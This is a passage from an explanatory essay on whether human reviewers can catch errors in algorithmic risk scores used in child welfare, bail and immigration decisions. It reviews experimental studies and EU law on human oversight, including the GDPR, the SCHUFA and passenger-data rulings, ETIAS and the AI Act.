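The gap between 66% and 57% does not prove that workers recognised wrong scores. Even someone who never looked at the score would agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones, because a correct score reflects facts in the file. But the workers did take the tool into account, since they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 58% before the tool arrived. They probably weighed the score against the call and the records, and relied on it less when it conflicted with them.

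Correcting individual decisions did not expose the fault. The researchers think workers might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the values used to calculate each score, but that they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

A follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. It estimated that a mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, and that the odds of such an investigation leading to services or a reopened case were about a quarter of the usual level. Neither estimate was statistically significant by the researchers' own standard, and the fault did not affect families at random. The two papers' findings are still compatible. Workers followed mistaken flags less often than correct ones, but apparently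 more often than they would have investigated the same families without a flag.

Judges in Maryland also received wrong recommendations when people miscalculated the recommended sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Bushway and co-authors found that the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but, in cases of violent crime, followed those that were too low. ICE officers showed the opposite tendency.

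### Reviewers who have only the software's facts

For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each would miss court or be arrested if released. Some participants also saw a score from the researchers' own model, which was about as accurate as the instruments courts use. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew whether each had missed court or been arrested. Any errors in the scores were the model's real mistakes, not ones the researchers had planted.

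At a 50% threshold, participants without the score wrongly rated 17.7% of compliant defendants as likely to break the terms of their release. The rate was 14.8% for participants with the score and 10.1% for the model alone, so participants would have done better to copy the model. Their opinions of the model's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on their 25 cases, and those most confident in their own answers tended to do worse.

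Participants had little chance of doing better, because the profiles contained only the five facts that the model used, plus race and sex. They had no additional source of information like the phone call at the hotline. Forecasting errors are also hard to see in advance, because the records may contain nothing that distinguishes the people in a risk group who will miss court from those who will attend. Participants may therefore have failed to pick out bad predictions as much because of the limited information as because of their own judgment. A Home Office caseworker who relied on an AI summary of an asylum interview would be in much the same position. An ICE officer who has just interviewed someone has more independent information, although some of the answers also go into the score.

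### Advice that fits a stereotype

Green and Chen measured the score's influence as

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *r* is the model's prediction for a defendant, *c* is the average estimate by people who did not see it, and *t* is the average by people who did. If people estimate 30% on their own and 44% after seeing a score of 50%, the influence is 0.7. When the score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, race made no difference. Participants were therefore readier to accept bad news about Black defendants from the same model.

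*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than an equivalent one from human experts. In the second, 904 people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence.

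The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but such alertness may fade. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes another experiment, in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

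In a study by the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some received recommendations from software that discriminated, and others from software that the researchers had programmed to be fair. The researchers report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever version of the software they had.

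The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote in an early summary that the professionals "largely ignored" the advice, which seems inconsistent with the 55% figure. Both descriptions could be right if each choice was between two applicants, because someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time. In either case, the professionals did not filter out the discrimination. A single biased recommendation may not look wrong, because the preferred applicant may be suitable. The fair software reduced gender bias in the final choices, which human oversight of the biased software had not done, but it did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

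Even an accurate score can change decisions in ways officials did not intend. In a 2021 study, Green and Chen asked 2,140 online participants to predict risk and to decide what to do about it. Seeing a score improved the predictions. It also made participants respond more strongly to differences in risk when deciding whom to detain before trial, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In decisions on government home-improvement loans, seeing a score made participants more cautious at every level of risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A reviewer could therefore correct every wrong score and still become stricter, because seeing a score draws attention to risk and away from the harm of detaining someone.

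### Own judgement first, explanations and feedback

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) has the widest comparison of remedies. Green and Chen assigned 1,156 people to bail cases and 732 to loan applications, had each person judge 40 cases, and varied how the score appeared. Each estimate *p* earned 1 − (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the person missed court, was arrested or defaulted, and 0 otherwise. In the table, 0% means participants did no better than people working without a score, and 100% means they did as well as the model.

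| What participants saw | Improvement, bail | Improvement, loans | Did they rely more on the better predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 46% | 68% | No, and less in bail cases |
| Score already filled in as the answer | No clear difference from score only | No clear difference from score only | No |
| Score after giving their own estimate | 60% | 82% | No |
| Score with the main reasons for it | No clear difference from score only | No clear difference from score only | Yes for loans, less in bail cases |
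| Score, then the true outcome of each case | 1% | 33% | No, and less in bail cases |

Having participants record their own estimate before seeing the score gave the most accurate results, though the advantage over just showing the score was small. It also cut the racial gap in how far a higher score raised people's estimates from 0.38 to 0.07, but it did not help people recognise bad predictions. Part of the gain came from practice, because participants' first estimates improved as they saw more scores. Across all the designs, people did better the more often they matched the model. Closer agreement is useful when the model is more accurate than the reviewer, but if the model had a fault like the one in the Dutch OxRec software, closer agreement would only carry that fault into the reviewer's estimates.

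Better evidence on catching errors comes from tasks where an answer is clearly right or wrong. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including asking for their own answer first. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff might resist them. Fogliato and colleagues describe the wider evidence on asking people to decide first as mixed. Even so, asking staff to decide first would create the record that the Dutch probation service lacked.

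Explanations did not make Green and Chen's participants more accurate. In an experiment that researchers described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. An explanation may still help someone who can compare it with the facts. For example, a detained person can say that a listed conviction belongs to somebody else, an error that online participants could not have detected.

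Feedback's poor results are surprising because agencies often propose training as a remedy. In the bail cases, participants matched the model 43% of the time on their first prediction and 26% on average after they began to see outcomes. Many started guessing 0% or 100%, presumably because each person had either complied or not. If 30% of people with a certain record miss court, always answering 30% earns 0.79 on average, while always answering 0% earns 0.70, even though 0% is exactly right for most of them. Feedback therefore made participants agree with the model less often without helping them choose when to disagree. Immigration officers would also get feedback only on the people they had released.

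### Uncertainty, planted errors and a second reviewer

A score of 40% expresses uncertainty about a person, but it does not show how far a reviewer should trust the model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people the AI's confidence in each prediction. People relied more on confident predictions, as the researchers had hoped, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks. A caseworker can use the model's confidence to decide which files to read closely, but this helps only if the files contain information the model didn't have.

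Planting errors is mainly a way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of baggage. An agency could mix files with known mistakes into the ordinary queue, using invented people so that nobody is harmed, and count how many its staff catch. It would also have to count how often they reject correct recommendations, or staff could pass the test by rejecting everything. None of the experiments on risk scores described here tested whether regular checks like these make reviewers more careful.

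The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining the two reviewers' answers. Suppose a tool errs in 10% of cases, and each reviewer catches 40% of its errors but wrongly reverses 5% of its correct outputs. If two such reviewers work independently and either can overturn the output, they catch 64% of the errors. They also reverse almost 10% of the correct outputs, so the final error rate rises to 12.4%. If both must object, they catch only 16% of the errors, but the final error rate falls to 8.6%. An agency that considers wrongful detention worse than wrongful release might still let either reviewer stop a detention.

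Real reviewers are rarely independent, because the second often knows what the first decided. In Allegheny County, reviewers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag but not to follow one. This makes it harder to disagree with a flag, and mistakes made by following one go unchecked.

### How far the participants resemble detention officers

Online workers, like busy officers, decide quickly. In Green and Chen's first experiment, the median participant finished in 12 minutes, which is under half a minute per defendant, including time spent on surveys. Green and Chen also cite research in which judges and financial professionals showed many of the same biases as laypeople, and one study in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less well than laypeople did. But the lower error rate of West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?* suggests that training can matter.

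The hotline workers are a closer comparison because they were trained officials deciding real cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. If detention officers do the same, the most harmful errors will be those that give an ordinary case an extreme score. There appears to be no comparable study of officials using a language model's advice in detention or asylum cases.

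Working conditions at the hotline also favoured careful review. The county could investigate only as many reports as its staff could handle, so each unnecessary investigation took time from another family. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on automated advice, while having to answer to other people reduced it. Detention officers with heavy caseloads work under time pressure, and the people they answer to are mostly supervisors in the same agency, who may worry more about a wrongful release than a wrongful detention.

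The largest difference between these experiments and immigration enforcement is in incentives. Green and Chen's prediction experiments paid participants for accuracy, with the same penalty for overestimates and underestimates of equal size. The ICE agent who testified in Oregon had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, so rejecting a doubtful lead could leave his team short of its target. None of these experiments gave participants a quota they could meet only by accepting the software's recommendations.

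## European Union rules on human oversight

The experiments provide mixed evidence that human reviewers can be trusted, but European Union law relies heavily on these reviewers. Two data protection laws from 2016 restrict decisions that software makes alone. The AI Act, in force since 2024, adds rules on what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand and do. These laws don't bind ICE or the Home Office, but their tests are useful for judging the tools those agencies use.

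### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. An agency that detains people would normally need such a law. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, or biometric data used to identify someone.

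Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive sets the equivalent rule for authorities that process data to prevent or prosecute crime or carry out sentences. It requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, which makes sense because a suspect can rarely refuse freely. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data.

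The purpose of the processing helps determine which law applies. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a case about airline passengers' data, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2022) held that the GDPR covers processing to control borders and combat illegal immigration, while the directive covers processing by a competent authority to fight terrorism and serious crime. The GDPR would therefore usually apply to an immigration agency's score for absconding. It is less clear which law applies to probation. The Dutch Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid assessed OxRec against the GDPR, although the tool predicts crime.

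Both provisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official's signature were enough to exempt a decision, an agency could avoid both provisions by having someone approve every output, so regulators ask whether the human involvement is meaningful. In advice that the Inspectorate quotes, the Dutch data protection authority says the official must know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision.

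### A score that counts as a decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, narrowed this loophole. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and supplies the scores to banks. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

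The court held that calculating the score was a decision under Article 22 if it played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not use Article 22 to make SCHUFA explain the score, and the bank generally could not explain it either. The CJEU declined to treat the score as only a preparatory act because doing so would have created that gap.

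The ruling allows such scores if they have a legal basis under one of the exceptions, and the person gets additional rights, including meaningful information about the logic involved. A law authorising the score must require sound statistical methods, measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and a way for the person to obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the result. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of a secret formula, had no comparable right to learn how it worked.

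According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, the result rested on the factual finding about the banks. Applying the judgment to a detention score would likewise require evidence of what officials do with the score. Suppose officials assess 1,000 people, of whom the software rates 200 high risk and 800 low risk. They detain 196 of the high-risk group and 320 of the low-risk group. Overall, they agree with the software in 68% of cases, but they detain 98% of the people it rates high risk. The 98% figure is the relevant one because the German finding concerned people with poor scores. An agency therefore could not avoid the ruling by showing that its staff often detain people rated low risk.

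By that measure, ICE's Risk Classification Assessment would be a strong candidate if European law applied to it, because officers almost never overrode its recommendations to detain. The Public Safety Assessment in Dane County would not be, because judges rejected nearly half of its recommendations for cash bail. A score that sets a minimum period of surveillance, as the Home Office's harm score appears to do, would be an even stronger candidate.

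The judgment leaves room for argument on two points. In the case before the CJEU, one organisation produced the score and another acted on it. A single agency that does both can explain the whole decision, which weakens the argument about a gap in protection, though the score may be just as decisive. The court also did not ask what the banks would have done without the score. The Dane County trial showed that agreement alone does not prove influence, so a court deciding whether a detention score was decisive should look for evidence that decisions agreed with the score and that the score influenced them.

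### Five wrong hits in six

*Ligue des droits humains* concerned a system in which a person reviews each result. Under the Passenger Name Record Directive, airlines send booking data on people flying into or out of the Union to a passenger information unit in each member state concerned. The unit's software compares the data with databases and with preset criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If it finds a match, the unit's staff must review that person's case before passing it to the police or another authority.

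According to European Commission figures cited by the CJEU, staff found that at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 had been flagged wrongly. The court still upheld the directive, but interpreted many of its provisions narrowly. It considered the system capable of helping to fight terrorism and serious crime, but held that the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

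The court then said that member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a hit is right and whether the software is discriminating. Reviewers may pass a case on only if it raises a reasonable suspicion. Any authority that receives the case must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's where the two conflict. The unit must also keep records of the review, whereas Home Office caseworkers have to explain only their rejections.

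The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention or review. If nobody can tell why the software flagged someone, the reviewer cannot check the hit properly and the passenger cannot challenge it. During the administrative procedure, the authority may keep the exact criteria secret, but the passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the software work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the case goes to court, the judge must have access to the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

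The staff rejected most hits, so they clearly did not accept them routinely. But the five-in-six figure does not show how many wrong hits they let through. Suppose 500 of 600 hits are wrong. Reviewers who catch 95% of the wrong hits and confirm all the right ones would still forward 125 people, 25 of them (one in five) wrongly. A later authority might catch some of these errors, but it may trust a case more because a colleague has already checked it.

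Another commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court never said how many false positives would make a system disproportionate. A rate that is tolerable for screening passengers could be intolerable for detention, because a passenger whom a reviewer clears may never know about the hit, while someone already in custody suffers the consequences of the error until the review is complete.

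### Manual processing in ETIAS

The EU has built a similar division of work into the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Visitors who don't need a visa will have to apply online before travelling to any of 30 European countries. Software will compare each application with EU databases, including those holding visa records, alerts on wanted people and criminal convictions of non-EU citizens. It will also check each one against a watchlist and risk indicators, which are combinations of characteristics linked to security, illegal immigration or epidemic risks.

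If the ETIAS software finds no hits, it grants the travel authorisation automatically. If it finds one, staff at Frontex, the EU border agency, check whether the data belong to the applicant. Unless they rule out the match, the application goes to a national unit for manual processing. The ETIAS regulation forbids national units from deciding automatically on the basis of a risk-indicator hit, so an official must assess that applicant individually.

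Officials have less discretion over other hits. If an alert refuses the applicant entry, the national unit must refuse the authorisation once staff have confirmed the person's identity. Staff can then correct a mistaken identity but not an unjustified alert, which the applicant must challenge separately. Still, ETIAS puts the human check where an error would harm the applicant, which is the reverse of Louisiana's parole rule.

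ETIAS had not started by mid-August 2026. In February, the *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the launch date and listed a 2027 start among common media mistakes. In July, McCarthy (2026), in *Europe Delays Start of ETIAS Until at Least 2027*, cited the *Financial Times* in reporting that the launch had been delayed. The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes* reported that the official website had dropped the earlier date. According to Jetsetter Guide's *ETIAS Stays Offline as EU Holds Back Launch Date* (2026), the system was not accepting applications on 12 August, and the European Commission had not formally announced a new launch year. A start before 2027 looked very unlikely because the EU plans to give several months' notice.

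### High-risk uses under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In policing, these include tools that assess the risk of someone offending or reoffending. In migration, they include tools that assess the risks posed by people entering or already in a member state, help officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications, or identify people. In the justice system, they include tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law. A score used in immigration detention decisions to predict absconding would probably fall into the migration category.

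Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the decision. A system may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, checks past decisions for unusual patterns, or does only preparatory work. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so an agency could not exempt an absconding score by calling it preparation for an official's decision. The US test in M-25-21 has no such fixed limit and depends on how much the output counts in the decision.

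Tools that sort or summarise documents are harder to classify. Extracting addresses from warrants, as ICE's ELITE does, might qualify as a narrow or preparatory task if the software did nothing else. Summarising an asylum interview also looks preparatory and may not involve profiling. But if the official reads the summary instead of the transcript, the tool materially influences the decision.

### What the overseer must be able to do

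Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. The Act also requires measures to keep them aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

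Dutch probation officers could depart from OxRec's score, so they had one of the abilities listed in Article 14. But they could not see the tool's weights, and their training exaggerated its accuracy, so they were poorly placed to interpret its output or notice a malfunction. Article 14 would therefore require much more than a way to reject the score. However, it does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Being aware of automation bias also helps little if the file contains nothing that would reveal a wrong prediction.

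The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database without the person's active involvement. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or removal. It is uncertain whether a scan like Mobile Fortify's counts as remote when the officer is standing in front of the person.

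A second check could prevent many errors. One reviewer as accurate as the volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues would accept about 20% of the closest false matches and confirm 67% of the true matches. If two such reviewers judged independently, both would accept only about 4% of those false matches, but both would confirm only 45% of the true ones. Real reviewers would probably catch fewer false matches than this, because a lookalike who fools one person may well fool another. Governments can reasonably argue that a busy border post cannot check every traveller this way, but that argument is weaker for an arrest, where officers can take fingerprints to settle a disagreement.

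Article 86 gives people the right to ask for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if they believe the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects. It need not be fully automated, so the right can apply even if an official reviewed the output carefully. EU or national law can restrict the right, and an explanation does not itself reverse a decision, but it could help a refused asylum applicant discover that the official had worked from a summary.

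### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for policing, migration and justice. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The table combines the amending law's new dates with the Act's transitional rules for existing systems.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
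|---|---|
| New systems for the listed uses, including policing, migration and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already subject to EU safety rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems that public authorities use | By 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |
| AI components of ETIAS and other large EU databases in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

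The Inspectorate gave August 2030 as the date when most of the duties for OxRec take effect, because the tool was already in use. That is a long delay for a system with known faults. The transitional rule may also discourage repairs, because retraining OxRec without migration background might count as a significant design change and bring the duties forward. In the meantime, the GDPR applies, as does the AI Act's ban on a few practices, including predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality.

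### Whether OxRec is an AI system

The AI Act's duties apply to OxRec only if it is an AI system. The Act defines one as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The probation service argued that OxRec falls outside this definition because it does not keep learning. The Inspectorate replied that the definition does not require a system to adapt. In its view, OxRec infers because its developers used data on Swedish prisoners with known outcomes to learn how the factors relate to reoffending.

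Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree that adaptation is optional but find it harder to decide whether OxRec makes inferences. OxRec uses Cox regression, a statistical method from the 1970s. Its developers chose in advance which factors to include and how they could combine, so the algorithm only estimated the weights. A neural network can also discover combinations that nobody specified. It might find, for example, that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. On a narrow reading of the Act, only this second kind of learning might count as inference.

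But the researchers find no firm technical boundary between statistics and machine learning. Computer scientists call naive Bayes, a simple method common in spam filters, machine learning, although it too only estimates weights within a fixed structure. Purpose may be a better guide, since classical statistics is mainly used to test explanations, while machine learning is used to predict new cases, as OxRec was built to do.

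The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, and the Commission has told members of the European Parliament that the Act does not explicitly exclude statistical methods. The guidelines exempt very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's, but OxRec combines too many factors to fit that exception comfortably. The guidelines are not binding, and Bijlsma and colleagues conclude that the CJEU will have to decide.

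A broad definition could cover decades-old formulas for credit, school dropout and heart disease, although only some of those uses would be high-risk, while a narrow one could exclude many of the tools that score people for reoffending, a use the Act expressly lists as high-risk. Excluding those tools seems worse for people facing detention, because a wrong score can do the same harm whichever method produced it.

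The Inspectorate's reason for excluding STATIC-99R and the two related instruments for sex offenders is less convincing. It said that people had devised their rules, but by its own account, the developers of STATIC-99R chose the factors most closely associated with reoffending and gave them points, so data shaped those rules too. Bijlsma and colleagues think the Act's exception for human-written rules is meant for simpler software, such as a database filter. They add that an instrument filled in on paper would not be machine-based.

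This dispute does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 11 of the directive, because they cover automated processing of any kind. A points score that officials wrote by hand, like ICE's Risk Classification Assessment, might fall outside the AI Act but would still be automated processing. The older laws therefore still matter for simple tools that strongly influence who is detained.

### Green's objection and the replies

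Ben Green's 2021 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that people are often unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. It also found that requiring this oversight anyway can make a faulty or controversial tool look acceptable and shift blame for its errors from the agency and the developer to the official who signs the decision.

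The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted a passenger-screening system in which at least five in six hits were wrong, largely because staff would review them. The Inspectorate thought OxRec met, at first sight, the definition of a banned crime-prediction system, but classed it as high-risk because the officer's final estimate does not rest solely on profiling. The officer's involvement thus helped make the tool lawful, even though no officer had noticed in seven years that it was using the wrong formula.

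Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness for high-risk systems, and many public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using one. Proper testing would probably have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas. Defending the Act on these grounds supports much of Green's case, because the defence relies on the institution to find faults that an individual reviewer cannot see.

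In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that human involvement can serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility, respecting someone's dignity or slowing down a process. A detained person may reasonably want a human reviewer to listen to them, even one who predicts no better than the software. But an agency that keeps a reviewer for these reasons should not present the review as protection against wrong scores.

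Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would require an agency to justify the tool, produce evidence that the human review works and win democratic approval before adopting it. The Allegheny County hotline study shows that researchers can gather such evidence, which could also help an agency defend a useful tool.

Democratic approval alone is a weaker safeguard. Louisiana's elected lawmakers made a low-risk score a condition of parole, but their vote did not correct individual ratings. Writing about the AI Act, Laux (2023) proposes building distrust into oversight. This means assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have poor incentives, and using collective decisions and outside checks to limit the damage. That approach would suit an agency whose reviewers are under pressure to detain people.

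The AI Act falls short of Green's proposal because it requires a public body to describe its human oversight measures in a rights assessment, but not to show that reviewers catch errors. Outsiders will also struggle to investigate, because agencies register high-risk policing and migration systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The passenger-data system shows why published figures are valuable. The Commission had to review that directive and report on it, and the judges learned from its report that most of the hits were wrong.
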